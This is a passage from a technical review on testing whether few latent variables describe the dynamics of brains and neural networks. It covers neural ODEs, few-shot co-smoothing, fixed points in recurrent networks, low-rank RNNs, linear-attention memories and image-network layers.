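This difference affects how complicated the rule for a small latent space can be. A GRU's latent variables are its own units, so with three latent variables its rule has only 36 parameters. The neural differential equation has a hidden layer of 128 units, so its rule has 899 parameters with the same number of latent variables.

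Sedler and colleagues introduced a measure called state R² to compare a model's latent variables with the true ones. It is the share of the variance in the latent variables that a linear function of the true variables (plus a constant) can explain. A low value means that the latent variables contain something the true state does not. The measure does not penalize latent variables for being linear mixtures of the true ones.

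The GRU needed 10 latent variables to reproduce the neural activity as well as the neural differential equation did with three. Its state R² peaked at 0.69, with 50 latent variables, while the neural differential equation reached 0.94 with three. The large GRU passed a test of 70-step rollouts, but a substantial part of its latent activity did not belong to the simulated system.

Comparing fixed points led to the same conclusion. The neural differential equation with three latent variables matched the true fixed points well. The large GRU had many additional directions in which states approached the fixed points, so its state could start far from the usual ones and then move towards them. All models did poorly on the central fixed point of the Lorenz system, which few trajectories approach, and missed a distant one in a third system, since a model can hardly learn the dynamics in regions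 that the data do not cover.

The neural differential equation performed better mostly because it had a larger network and because it added a change to the previous state instead of computing the next state from scratch. Removing either feature made the model much worse. Computing in continuous time made little difference.

With real recordings, researchers do not know the true state, so they would have to choose the number of latent variables by prediction error. This would have worked for the Arneodo system, where using more than three barely reduced the error. For the more chaotic Lorenz system, neural differential equations with five or ten latent variables predicted better than those with three, although they matched the true state less well. Sedler and colleagues suspect the extra variables help correct small errors in the starting state before chaos amplifies them.

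### Latent variables that the output hides

A model can have latent variables that affect its later states but not its present output. In the stored-list example, nine of the ten latent variables do not affect the decoder's output at any one moment. Training does not penalise such variables and rewards them if they improve later predictions.

In *Expressive dynamics models with nonlinear injective readouts enable reliable recovery* (2023), Versteeg, Sedler and colleagues tried to prevent this with an injective decoder, which gives different outputs for different latent states. Their model, ODIN, adds zeros to the latent vector until it has one entry per neuron, then changes it in 20 small, approximately reversible steps. Every change in the latent state should therefore affect the predicted activity.

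They again used the Arneodo system, this time with 12 neurons whose firing rates depended nonlinearly on the state. They compared 75 models, combining three kinds of decoder (linear, an ordinary neural network and ODIN's) with five sizes of latent space and five random starting points. With the correct three latent variables, the average state R² was 0.70 for the linear decoder, 0.89 for the ordinary network and 0.93 for ODIN. With more latent variables, the ordinary network's R² fell rapidly, while ODIN's remained high.

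In a separate test with linearly mixed data, models with a linear decoder and ten latent variables used only about four independent directions to produce their output. The other six or so directions did not affect the predicted activity at the same moment, yet these models reconstructed the activity better than models with three latent variables.

A high state R² is not sufficient evidence either. If a model's only latent variable copied one of the three true variables, its state R² would be 1, because the true state fully explains that latent variable. Versteeg and colleagues therefore also require good reconstruction.

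The reverse comparison, which predicts known variables from the latent ones, has the opposite weakness. It detects missing information but not superfluous latent variables. Chen and colleagues used it for their pendulums, where this weakness mattered less because the narrow layer had room for few extra variables.

A model may recover the right states but still learn the wrong rule for how they change. *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) tested models on the classic equations for a neuron's electrical impulse, which contain hidden variables besides the voltage. The models received only the current and the voltage. The paper's main conclusion about these models is given in its subtitle, "State Recovery Does Not Certify Mechanism".

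The true state is unknown for recordings from a monkey's motor cortex during a reaching task, so Versteeg and colleagues scored models by how well they predicted 35 neurons from the activity of 137 others, a test called co-smoothing. ODIN scored 0.333 bits per spike with 10 latent variables, compared with 0.287 for a linear decoder with 25. An older recurrent model with 100 latent variables beat ODIN. The ordinary nonlinear decoder did about as well as ODIN, so co-smoothing did not show the difference between them that had been clear in the simulations.

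To make such comparisons easier, Versteeg, McCart and colleagues (2025) released the *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*, a collection of simulated datasets and measures of model quality, and have since published it as a toolkit. A Princeton thesis, *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark extended to Neural ODE Models of Perceptual Decision-Making*, tested the benchmark's measures on networks trained to make decisions from random clicks. Measures of how well a model reproduces the activity were robust across models, but state R² was reliable only for low-dimensional ones. Some models also fitted the activity but did not preserve the original network's characteristic timescales, so they failed to reproduce its long-run behaviour.

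### The few-shot test

In *When predict can also explain*, Dabholkar and Barak (2024) looked for a prediction test that would detect unnecessary latent variables without access to the true state. They used hidden Markov models, which move at random between a fixed number of hidden states and produce observations that depend on the current state. The true system cycled through four states, with occasional errors. They trained 400 models with 4 to 15 states on its output.

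All of the models did well at co-smoothing. Decoding the true state from a model's latent state also generally worked well. But the error in decoding a model's latent state from the true state varied widely and had little correlation with the co-smoothing score. One model with eight states, for example, contained the correct cycle plus extra states that led into and out of it. The extra states did not harm its predictions because they produced the same observations as the correct states.

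The proposed remedy, few-shot co-smoothing, keeps the trained encoder fixed and trains a new decoder for additional neurons on only k trials. If a model has split one true state into two, the new decoder must learn the same output separately for each, from fewer examples.

Dabholkar and Barak work out a small case. A neuron fires with the same probability p at each of two time steps. The better model represents both steps in the same way, so it can estimate p from all 2k observations, with a variance of p(1 − p)/(2k). The worse model uses a separate latent state for each step and must estimate p twice, each time from k observations, with a variance of p(1 − p)/k. The loss in expected log-likelihood is then approximately

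1/(2k) for the better model and 1/k for the worse one

With 6 trials, these losses are 0.083 and 0.167. With 1,000 trials, they are 0.0005 and 0.001, which would be hard to tell apart. This is why ordinary co-smoothing, which trains its decoder on all the data, can miss the difference.

Among the models with nearly perfect co-smoothing, those with higher scores after six trials had fewer superfluous dynamics. However, the test does not check the latent rule directly. It also depends on k, since noise dominates when k is too small and the effect disappears when k is too large. Dabholkar and Barak chose k = 128 for the monkey recordings because it separated their models, and they tested only one dataset.

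### Stability across training runs

If a latent variable describes the system, it should reappear after retraining the model from a different random initialization. The coordinates may differ between runs, so researchers have to align them before comparing runs, or compare eigenvalues instead.

The true state is unknown for the monkey recordings, so Dabholkar and Barak compared models with each other instead. They selected models with high co-smoothing scores and used linear regression to predict each model's latent variables from those of every other model. All of these models should contain the true state, but their superfluous features should differ. A model whose latent variables can be predicted from those of every other model should therefore have few superfluous features. Models that did well on this measure also tended to do well on the few-shot test, but ordinary co-smoothing scores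 did not show the same relationship.

In the simulations with hidden Markov models, this comparison matched the truth even more closely than the few-shot test. But it requires training many models and cannot detect an error they all share. In *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, adding current branches to the models made the learned coordinates vary less between fits, but this did not establish that the models had recovered the dynamics.

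### Partial recordings

So far, the models have had enough measurements to infer the full state. Brain recordings usually cover a small fraction of a circuit, and the unrecorded neurons can make a wrong mechanism fit the data.

Imagine a relay of 100 neurons, each of which copies the previous one a step later. One further neuron, y, fires whenever any neuron in the relay was active one step earlier. After a single input pulse, y stays on for 100 steps and then switches off. Someone who records only y might fit the rule

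y(t+1) = a·y(t)

The variable y is on for 100 steps and stays on after 99 of them, so least squares gives a = 0.99. The fitted model looks like a neuron that sustains its own activity, which slowly decays. In the real circuit, no neuron excites itself, directly or through a loop, and all the eigenvalues are zero. If the recording ends before the pulse leaves the relay, the fit gives a = 1. Every value of y is then a fixed point, and these points form a line attractor, which could store a quantity indefinitely.

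Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024) study this problem in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*. They trained one recurrent network to imitate the activity of another while observing only some of its units. The imitation could have spurious attractors when the original circuit had none, including when that circuit worked much like the relay. This happened even under fairly ideal conditions, such as when the input was known.

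Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues (2025) estimate how many neurons one would need in *Latent computing by biological neural networks*. In a simple model of a memory with two stable states, the error in the reconstructed latent dynamics is proportional to

τ/√N

where τ is the timescale of the latent variable and N is the number of recorded neurons, as long as N is a small part of the circuit. Halving the error takes four times as many neurons, and a latent variable that changes ten times more slowly needs a hundred times as many for the same accuracy. Dinc and colleagues suggest that thousands of neurons may be enough to read out what a brain area represents at one moment, but that predicting its activity over several seconds may require millions.

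Researchers can record every unit of an artificial network, but they still have a partial recording if they analyse only one layer or one token's vector while other parts of the network influence what happens next.

### Intervention

The relay model and the self-sustaining neuron model fit the undisturbed recording almost equally well, but silencing y for a single step can distinguish them. The fitted model predicts that y stays off, whereas in the real circuit the relay switches it back on at the next step.

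The general test is to change the system's activity so that a latent variable takes a new value, then check whether the system evolves as the latent model predicts. This test rules out latent variables that only correlate with the true ones, because changing a variable that is only correlated does not have the predicted effect.

Neuroscientists have tested a proposed line attractor in the mouse hypothalamus by perturbing neural activity. *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state* found the attractor by fitting a dynamical model to recordings, and noted that a definitive test would require perturbing the activity. Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024) did this in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, using light to stimulate selected neurons. As a line attractor predicts, successive pushes along the proposed line added up and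 the activity persisted, while activity pushed off the line quickly returned to it.

Simulations can show how an otherwise good model fails. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) fitted models to a simulated zebrafish whose circuit was known. One model could use any connections. Another was constrained by a list of which neurons in one population could connect to which in another, without the connection strengths. When the researchers pushed the activity to an extreme value and let it relax, the free model oscillated and decayed at the wrong rate, while the constrained model closely followed the true circuit. The free model had largely missed the input from one population to the other and relied on false connections within the receiving population.

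Interventions are harder to carry out in a brain than in an artificial network. In a study of human recordings, *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) excluded the electrodes at the stimulated sites because the stimulation distorted their signals. Artificial networks avoid this problem, but an intervention may put the network in a state it never reaches on its own. An unexpected response then shows that the latent model fails for that state, though it may still hold for the usual ones. Likewise, a successful test supports the model only for the kinds of intervention tested.

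### The list of tests

The tests are listed here roughly from weakest to strongest. The random-walk baseline and the few-shot test supplement the others.

1. Reconstruction test: the latent variables suffice to rebuild data that the model did not see in training.
2. Random-walk baseline: the data look lower-dimensional than a random walk with matching steps and drift.
3. Rollout test: the latent rule predicts many steps ahead from a starting state that contains no information about the future.
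4. Long-run test: the model has the system's fixed points, eigenvalues and Lyapunov exponents.
5. Known-variable test: the latent variables predict the known state variables, and the known variables predict the latent ones.
6. Few-shot test: a new decoder can learn from the latent variables with few examples.
7. Repeat-run test: separate training runs agree after alignment.
8. Intervention test: after someone changes a latent variable, the system responds as the latent model predicts.

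## Recurrent networks

Recurrent networks are the most direct case because their hidden vector h is a true state that follows a fixed rule, h(t+1) = F(h(t), x(t)), where x is the input. Researchers can also record every entry of h. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) has two state vectors, because each unit also has an internal memory cell. The open question is whether a few variables can replace the hundreds of entries in h.

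### Fixed points and slow points

Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, look for states at which the network barely moves. Their networks run in continuous time. For a network with discrete steps, the quantity to minimise is

q(h) = ½‖F(h, x) − h‖²

with x held constant, usually at zero. An optimiser starts from states that the network visited during its task and adjusts h, but not the weights, to reduce q. If q reaches zero, h is a fixed point. If q is merely small, h is a slow point, where the network may linger for longer than the task lasts.

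Running the network forwards would find only the stable fixed points. A saddle attracts states along some directions and repels them along others, so trajectories rarely end there. Minimising q can still find it.

Close to a fixed point, the update rule is approximately linear, as in the learned pendulum models, and each step multiplies a displacement along an eigenvector by the eigenvalue λ. If |λ| is below 1, the displacement shrinks to 37% of its size in 1/|ln|λ|| steps, which is 1.4 steps for λ = 0.5, about 100 for 0.99 and about 1,000 for 0.999. An eigenvalue nearer 1 therefore indicates longer memory along its eigenvector. In continuous time, the boundary between decay and growth is a real part of 0 instead of a magnitude of 1.

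Sussillo and Barak show why slow points matter with a system of two variables:

h₁′ = h₂ − (h₁² + ¼ + a)

h₂′ = h₁ − h₂

For negative a, the system has two fixed points, which merge at a = 0 and disappear for positive a. When a is slightly positive, the speed near (½, ½) is only about 0.7a, so trajectories converge on this region and move through it slowly, but a search for exact fixed points would miss it.

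Sussillo and Barak's largest network had 1,000 units and stored the sign of the latest pulse on each of three inputs. Searching from 600 starting states, they found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of signs. Another 16 were saddles with one unstable direction, and the remaining two, with four unstable directions each, had no obvious function. To test what the saddles do, they gradually increased the size of an input pulse. The network's trajectory passed closer to a saddle with each increase, until the pulse was large enough to switch the network to another memory.

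Fixed points can also explain behaviour far from them. A network of 200 units produced sine waves at 51 frequencies, each selected by a constant input. Each input produced an unstable fixed point in the middle of the oscillation, and the imaginary part of its eigenvalues closely matched the target frequency.

A third network, with 100 units, had to output the average of the last two pulses, so it needed to store two continuous quantities. Its slow points formed a two-dimensional sheet, with two eigenvalues near zero at each point and fast decay in all other directions. Sussillo and Barak then replaced the network with a series of linear systems, always using the one from the nearest slow point. The replacement's mean squared error was 0.0067 for storing a new pulse and 0.074 for moving the previous pulse into the older slot.

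### Sentiment as a position on a line

*Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) applies this method to networks that read a review word by word and classify it as positive or negative. It studies four types of recurrent network trained on three collections of reviews. The main example is an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews.

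Two or three principal components explained about 90% of the variance in the trained network's states over 1,000 reviews. Three components would also explain about 83% of the variance in a single random walk, but independent walks would not share the same three directions. The states of untrained networks spread over many more dimensions.

The search found about 500 approximate fixed points along a curve in the direction of the output weights. Without input, the network's state nearly stopped changing within a few steps. At each fixed point, the slowest mode decayed with a time constant of about 1,000 words, the next two with time constants of about 100, and the others faster. Over an average review of about 175 words, the slowest mode retains about 84% of a displacement, and the next two retain about 17%.

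The linear approximation also shows how a single word affects the result. Let r and ℓ be the right and left eigenvectors of the slowest mode, and let B be the matrix of derivatives of F with respect to the input. A word x read k steps before the end contributes

λᵏ r (ℓ · Bx)

to the final state. The number ℓ · Bx sets how far the word pushes the state, and r sets the direction. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that positive and negative words gave numbers of opposite sign, while neutral words gave numbers near zero. The direction r lay along the curve of fixed points. Since λᵏ stays close to 1, a word counts almost equally wherever it appears. The network is therefore mostly adding up positive and negative words, and its position on the curve, a line attractor, holds the running total.

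Nearly all the combinations of network and dataset used this mechanism, but the task requires little else. A classifier that ignores word order reached 93.4% accuracy on Yelp, compared with 95.8% for the best recurrent network. On IMDB film reviews, it reached 88.5%, higher than all four recurrent networks.

The linear approximation had a typical error of about 10% after one step. These errors accumulated over a whole review, and the linearised network classified much less accurately than the LSTM. A linear model trained directly on the task was only about 3% worse than the LSTM, so the linearised network's poor accuracy was due to the approximation rather than the limits of linear models.

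Position on the line also does not fully determine how the network should respond to the next word. The network could be at the same position after "not" as after "the", yet a following "bad" should move it in opposite directions. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) examined this with an artificial task in which "extremely" strengthened the next word and "not" reversed the meaning of words over four steps. A GRU network again had a line attractor with one eigenvalue near 1, but it also had faster modes that carried the effect of each modifier and then decayed. Keeping only the slowest mode would discard variables needed to predict the network's next state.

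### One linear map for the whole network

Linearisation gives a different matrix at each fixed point, whereas Naiman and Azencot (2021) fit one matrix to all the recorded states in *A Koopman Approach to Understanding Sequence Neural Models*. Their method, KANN, is a form of dynamic mode decomposition. It expresses the hidden states in principal components and uses least squares to find the matrix that best maps each state to the next.

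Naiman and Azencot applied the method to a GRU with 256 units, trained on IMDB reviews, and found four eigenvalues with magnitudes above 0.99. They contrast this with the single dominant mode reported by Maheswaranathan and colleagues. By the earlier paper's measure of duration, however, the four modes last roughly 10,000, 285 and 172 steps, with a complex pair sharing the last value. Maheswaranathan and colleagues had also found two modes lasting about 100 words but set them aside for simplicity, so the disagreement is smaller than it seems.

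The eigenvectors were easier to interpret than individual units. The state's projection onto the first two rose at positive words such as "amazing", and its projection onto the next two rose at negative words such as "mess". Another eigenvector responded to phrases such as "not bad".

KANN's predictions gave the same classification as the network for over 99% of the test reviews. The average relative squared error of the predicted states was 0.095, so the typical error was about 31% of the state's length. The 10% error of the local linearisation is not squared. KANN did better on an LSTM autoencoder with 64 units that reconstructed heartbeats. The squared error was 0.0056, or a typical error of about 7.5% of the state's length, and KANN gave the same classification of beats as normal or abnormal as the network more than 97% of the time. Different pairs of eigenvectors reproduced different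 features of the heartbeat, such as an early dip and a late peak.

These are one-step predictions from true states, which is a much easier test than a rollout. The reviews were also padded to 1,000 tokens, and more than 98% of them have at least 200 tokens of padding. If the state barely changes during the padding, the padding favours eigenvalues near 1 and makes the next state easy to predict. The matrix also does not account for the input, so it describes the average motion under a particular set of reviews rather than the rule F.

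A linear map on the hidden state cannot represent a one-bit memory, which has two separate stable states. If a linear map leaves two points fixed, it also leaves every other point on the line through them fixed. Modeling a one-bit memory therefore requires either a linear map on nonlinear functions of the state or a nonlinear map.

### A network that reduces exactly to one variable

For some networks, the reduction to a few variables is exact and follows from the weights. Consider N units in continuous time:

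hᵢ′ = −hᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ tanh(hⱼ)

Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017), in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, study weights that include a part of the form

Wᵢⱼ = mᵢnⱼ/N

This matrix has rank one, which means that all its columns are multiples of the same vector, m. Suppose there are no other connections. Unit i then receives mᵢ times the number (1/N) Σⱼ nⱼ tanh(hⱼ), which is the same for every unit. The connections can therefore push the state only along m, and any activity in other directions decays as e^(−t). In the long run h = km, where the single variable k obeys

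k′ = −k + (1/N) Σⱼ nⱼ tanh(kmⱼ)

Now let every entry of m be +1 or −1, and let n = gm, where g is the gain. Since tanh(−k) = −tanh(k), every term in the sum equals g tanh(k), and the equation becomes

k′ = −k + g tanh(k)

This holds for any number of units. With 1,000 of them, one variable replaces 1,000 activations and a million weights.

If g is at most 1, the only fixed point is k = 0, and the network loses information about its starting state. At g = 2, k = 0 is unstable and there are stable fixed points at about k = ±1.92. The network can then store one bit, which an input pulse along m can flip.

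At exactly g = 1, the state decays very slowly near zero. The fall in k from 0.1 to 0.05 takes about 450 units of time, compared with about 7 at g = 0.9. A network can therefore hold a graded quantity for a long time, as a line attractor does, but only if its weights are finely balanced.

With R such terms in the weights, the network has rank R and needs R latent variables, plus up to one for each input. Dinc and colleagues trained a rank-two network to store two bits and found four attractors in the plane of its two latent variables. A constant input to one channel removed two of them. They also show that if the latent variables must be linear functions of the activity, the possible choices of coordinates differ only by linear transformations.

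Neural activity can span many directions even when a few variables describe it. If the entries of m have different sizes, the firing rates tanh(kmᵢ) trace a curve as k changes, and the curve's embedding dimension can be much higher than one.

Low rank puts little restriction on the kind of dynamics a recurrent network can produce. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi, Lambiotte and Goriely (2026), in *Embedding stochastic dynamics in latent manifolds of recurrent neural networks*, point out that the rule governing the latent variables of such a network has the form of a neural network with one hidden layer, which can approximate any continuous function. They used this to build networks that follow known noisy systems in a few latent variables, including a van der Pol oscillator (64 units) and the Lorenz system (512 units). They also show that with symmetric low-rank weights the state can only move downhill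 on an energy landscape, so a sustained oscillation requires asymmetric weights. Because these networks were built to follow chosen systems, they don't show what ordinary training produces.

Their construction places the noise inside the latent subspace, whereas independent noise in each unit can add latent variables. *Probing the relationship between linear dynamical systems and low-rank recurrent neural network models* (Valente, Ostojic and Pillow, 2021) proves that a linear network of rank R stays within R dimensions without noise but may need up to 2R latent variables with it. Noise can push the state off the directions in m, and the weights then project it onto the directions in n, which may differ from those in m.

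Random connections disrupt the reduction more. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic added them to the rank-one part and found that they spread activity into the other N − 1 directions and weakened the organisation along m. When the random part was strong enough, the activity became chaotic. If the two parts had comparable strength, the average activity still followed m, but individual units fluctuated in many dimensions, so the single variable described the average but not the whole state.

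### Networks trained without a rank limit

Ordinary training does not limit the rank of a recurrent network's weights. *Extracting computational mechanisms from neural data using low-rank RNNs* (Valente, Pillow and Ostojic, 2022) therefore introduces LINT, a method that trains a second, low-rank network to reproduce the activity of the first.

In one task, a network received two noisy signals and a cue indicating which signal to classify as positive or negative. A rank-one network accurately reproduced the trained network's activity and gave the right answers through the original output weights. A rank-two network was enough for a task that required comparing two stimuli separated by a delay.

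The rank of the trained weight matrix is a poor guide to the number of variables, because many of the weights may have little effect on the states that the network visits. On the first task, the alternative of keeping only the matrix's largest components needed rank four or five to do as well, and a much higher rank under some training settings.

Valente and colleagues also used the rank-one model to predict the effect of silencing units in the original network. The model contained two groups of units, and silencing either group impaired performance under one cue but not the other. Silencing the same units in the original network had the same effect, although the groups were not apparent from that network's weights.

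Results were weaker for recordings from two monkeys performing a similar task. Rank-one models explained 66% and 57% of the variance in conditions left out of the fitting, even though the data had been reduced to the first 12 principal components, which favours a low-dimensional model.

A related approach is to train a much smaller network on the activity of a large one. Jazayeri and Ostojic describe a case where this produced a model with two latent variables for a task that required inference at two levels.

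### How the task sets the dimension

In most of these examples, one could have guessed the number of variables from the task. For example, choosing between two sentiments requires one running total. According to *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), the attractors of networks that sort text into N classes generally form a simplex with N − 1 dimensions, which is a line for two classes, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. N − 1 dimensions are enough because only the relative evidence for the classes matters.

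Valente and colleagues trained networks to report the K-th most recent of a series of positive and negative pulses, which requires a memory of at least K bits. They found that the rank LINT needed grew linearly with K. They acknowledge that their other tasks are particularly prone to low-dimensional solutions, and Sussillo and Barak likewise describe their own tasks as intentionally simple.

So a sentiment network's single dominant variable is weak evidence that networks with broader abilities have only a few. The analyses are more informative about how a network uses its variables. From the task alone, a researcher would not have predicted the redundant saddles in the three-bit memory or the two groups of units that handle the cues.

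### State-space language models

State-space models such as Mamba apply recurrence to language on a much larger scale. Each layer keeps a memory of fixed size and updates it with every token, whereas an ordinary transformer stores more as the text grows. In the closely related linear-attention models, the memory is a matrix S. The simplest update is

S(t) = S(t−1) + v(t)a(t)ᵀ

where v is the content to store and a is its address (usually called the value and the key). Multiplying S by a similar address later retrieves the content.

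Without a new token, S does not change. Every state of such a layer is therefore a fixed point where all eigenvalues of the update's Jacobian equal 1, so fixed-point analysis of a single layer cannot show which directions the model uses. Researchers have instead measured the rank of S. Each token adds a rank-one matrix, so after t tokens the rank of S, a d × d matrix, is at most the smaller of t and d. *State Rank Dynamics in Linear Attention LLMs* (2026) proves this for the simple update and for DeltaNet, a variant that can overwrite old content. Once t reaches d, new content may have to share directions with old content.

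In practice, models use less of this space. *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* (2026) confirms earlier findings that the memories of pretrained models are effectively low-rank. It measures effective rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of them. A matrix with one singular value of 10 and 127 of 0.5 has an ordinary rank of 128 but an effective rank of about 1.3.

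But a state matrix with low rank at one moment may still require many state variables. A 128 × 128 matrix of rank one takes 255 numbers to specify, and if its directions change from token to token, the states can together span all 16,384 dimensions. *SPARE* (2026), which compresses the memories of language models that combine recurrent layers with ordinary attention, notes that effective rank varies considerably between layers and between the parallel memories within a layer, and that a low value does not guarantee that the informative directions stay fixed. To count state variables, one would need to collect S over many tokens and texts, estimate the dimension of the whole set, and test whether a closed rule predicts the next state.

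That count would also have to include every layer. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) analyses a simplified model that must recall which items appeared together earlier in a sequence. For this task, several layers are equivalent to a single layer with their combined memory.

For some tasks, a recurrent network's state has no short description. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) considers sequences of zeros and ones in which the probability of the next symbol depends on the previous k symbols. The model is not given these probabilities and must estimate them by counting what followed each of the 2ᵏ possible contexts. In any recurrent model that does this accurately, the number of state dimensions times the bits of precision per dimension must grow in proportion to 2ᵏ, regardless of the number of layers. With k = 10 there are 1,024 contexts, and an autoencoder that reduced the state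 to a few numbers of ordinary precision would lose counts that the model needs to make predictions.

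## Image networks: change across layers and during training

A recurrent network updates one state vector with the same rule at every step. An image classifier instead passes each picture once through a series of layers, each with its own weights, so treating the layers as time steps takes some care. Training can also serve as the time axis, since the network's weights change thousands of times as it trains.

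### Layers as time steps

Let x(l) be all the activations of layer l. In a simple feedforward network the later layers receive nothing else, so x(l) fixes everything that follows. But the rule depends on the layer:

x(l+1) = F_l(x(l))

In a convolutional network, the layers also differ in size. One layer might hold 64 numbers at each of 56 × 56 positions, or 200,704 in total, and a later one 128 numbers at each of 28 × 28 positions, or 100,352. These layers have no common state space, so their vectors cannot be subtracted to measure how far the state has moved. Fixed points and eigenvectors are also undefined, because both require comparing a vector with what the rule turns it into. Padding the shorter vector with zeros makes the lengths equal, but entry 500 of one layer still measures something different from entry 500 of the next.

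Even if all the layers were the same size, the rule would change from one layer to the next. Adding the layer number to the state formally gives a fixed rule, which maps (l, x) to (l + 1, F_l(x)). But l increases at every step, so this system never settles or returns to an earlier state.

Residual networks (ResNets) solve most of the size problem. Each block computes a change and adds it to its input:

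x(l+1) = x(l) + f_l(x(l))

The two vectors must be the same size for this addition, so they share a state space. Convolutional ResNets usually shrink the image a few times, which divides them into stages, each with its own state space. A vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them as tokens, keeps the same size throughout. In both architectures, f_l differs from block to block. *Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing Transformer Training Instability* (2026) therefore treats each layer as having its own linear operator, which researchers must estimate separately.

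The residual equation has the form of Euler's method. For the differential equation dx/dt = g(x, t), a step of length h gives

x(t+h) ≈ x(t) + h·g(x(t), t)

and this matches a residual block if h·g equals f_l. The comparison is a good reason to ask whether a block amplifies or damps small differences. A small difference δ at the block's input becomes approximately (I + J_l)δ at its output, where J_l is the matrix of derivatives of f_l.

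But the comparison does not show that the network behaves like a smooth flow. That would require each block to make a small change and the rule to vary gradually from block to block. Suppose x is a single number and a block adds f(x) = −2x to it. The block then turns 1 into −1 and −1 into 1. No smooth differential equation in one variable can do this, because the two solutions would have to pass through the same value at the same moment, and from then on they would be identical.

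Jacobs, Fel and colleagues argue in *Block Recurrent Dynamics in Vision Transformers* that many layers of a trained vision transformer do nearly the same thing, and that a few distinct blocks, applied repeatedly, can accurately reproduce the whole series of layers. If so, it matters less that the update rule can change between layers. While one block repeats, the rule stays fixed and the layer number acts as a time step, as in a recurrent network. They also report that the states move towards regions that depend on the image's class and recover from small perturbations, and that the updates in late layers use few directions.

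Similar activations in neighbouring layers would be weak evidence that the layers apply the same rule, because a residual block that adds a small change leaves the activations similar whatever rule it applies. Reproducing the computation with repeated blocks is a stricter test. The result concerns transformers. Convolutional networks whose activations change size between stages would need at least one block per stage.

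### How many dimensions the layers use

In 2019, Ansuini and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of the activations in each layer of convolutional image classifiers. This dimension was far smaller than the number of units, and it rose over the first layers before falling towards the output. Networks with a lower dimension in the last hidden layer tended to classify new images more accurately. PCA did not show the same pattern, which suggests that the activations lie on curved surfaces.

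The rise in estimated dimension is surprising because an ordinary layer stretches distances by at most a fixed factor, so it cannot increase the true dimension of a set of activations. But it can enlarge variation that was previously too small to affect the distances between neighbouring points, which raises the estimate even though the true dimension has stayed the same or fallen. The later fall in the estimate could reflect a fall in the true dimension, since a layer can discard information, such as where in the picture an object is.

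Residual connections affect how many linear directions remain in use across layers. *Representations Have Trajectories* (2026) examined 48 training runs of vision transformers with 3, 6 or 9 blocks, some without residual connections, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In nine-block models without these connections, the effective rank, which measures how many directions are in use but by a different formula from the one for linear-attention memories, fell from about 39.7 at the first block to 11.3 at the most contracted layer. In two of these eight runs, the representations contracted almost to a single direction and the model classified images no better than chance. Models with residual connections kept a much higher rank.

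Suppose that every layer of a linear network multiplies one direction by 1 and another by 0.5. After nine layers, the second direction is 512 times weaker than the first. With residual connections, the factors are 2 and 1.5, and the second direction is only about 13 times weaker after nine layers. A low dimension in a deep layer can therefore mean that the network has lost information it needs rather than found a few governing variables.

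### Replacing layers with linear maps

A layer's effect is easier to analyse if a linear map can replace the layer without much harm. Aswani, Jabari and Shafique (2024), in *Representing Neural Network Layers as Linear Operations via Koopman Operator Theory*, fitted such maps to recorded activations with dynamic mode decomposition. They padded the vectors where layers differed in width and used time-delayed coordinates, which combine several successive snapshots into one vector.

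With layers replaced in this way, a network trained on Yin-Yang, a synthetic pattern of points in three classes, reached up to 97.3% accuracy, compared with 98.4% for the original. A network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, reached up to 95.8%, compared with 97.2%. Both were multilayer perceptrons, in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer. Aswani and colleagues left convolution and attention to future work. The tasks are also easy, since a linear classifier recognises roughly 92% of MNIST digits.

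A linear map can successfully replace a layer on the images in a dataset even if the layer is not linear on other images. Many networks use units that output max(0, a), where a is the weighted sum of their inputs. If a is positive for every image in the data, the unit is linear on those images and a fitted linear map reproduces it exactly, but the map fails on any image for which a < 0.

The fitted map is also a single matrix for all the recorded activations, whereas a layer's matrix of derivatives changes with the input, as *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* points out. The small loss of accuracy in these perceptrons therefore shows that a linear map is adequate for the images they were likely to receive. The map may still have as many variables as the layer it replaces.

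Aswani and Jabari (2026), in *Koopman Autoencoders Learn Neural Representation Dynamics*, also learn the coordinates. Their autoencoder converts a network's activations into a space where a linear rule predicts how they change from input to output. This also makes the transformation easier to edit. The aim is to make the dynamics linear, which may take more variables rather than fewer.

### The attractors of an autoencoder

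An image autoencoder can supply the fixed rule that a classifier lacks. Decoding a latent vector and encoding the result gives another latent vector in the same space:

z(t+1) = E(D(z(t)))

Fumero, Moschella and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models*, apply this map repeatedly and measure time by the number of repetitions. The arrow E(D(z)) − z runs from each point z to where the next repetition takes it. If the autoencoder reproduced every code exactly, all the arrows would have length zero and every point would be a fixed point. Attractors appear because training tends to make the map contract near the data, so that neighbouring codes move closer together. Weight decay, a narrow middle layer and training on noisy or partly masked images all encourage this contraction.

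The arrows generally point towards more probable data. Take data with a normal distribution around zero and variance s², and train a network to remove added noise of variance σ². The best estimate of the original value is

x·s²/(s² + σ²)

The arrow from x is therefore −x·σ²/(s² + σ²), which points towards zero, where the data are densest. Repeating the map leads to zero from any starting point. Fumero and colleagues prove more generally that if the map contracts, the arrows are locally proportional to the gradient of the codes' log probability density.

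In the example, the attractor is the average of the data and may not resemble any single training example. A network whose capacity is very large relative to its training set can instead have the training examples themselves as attractors. *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory* (2019) found that such attractors were common, and that an autoencoder could recover its training examples from corrupted versions.

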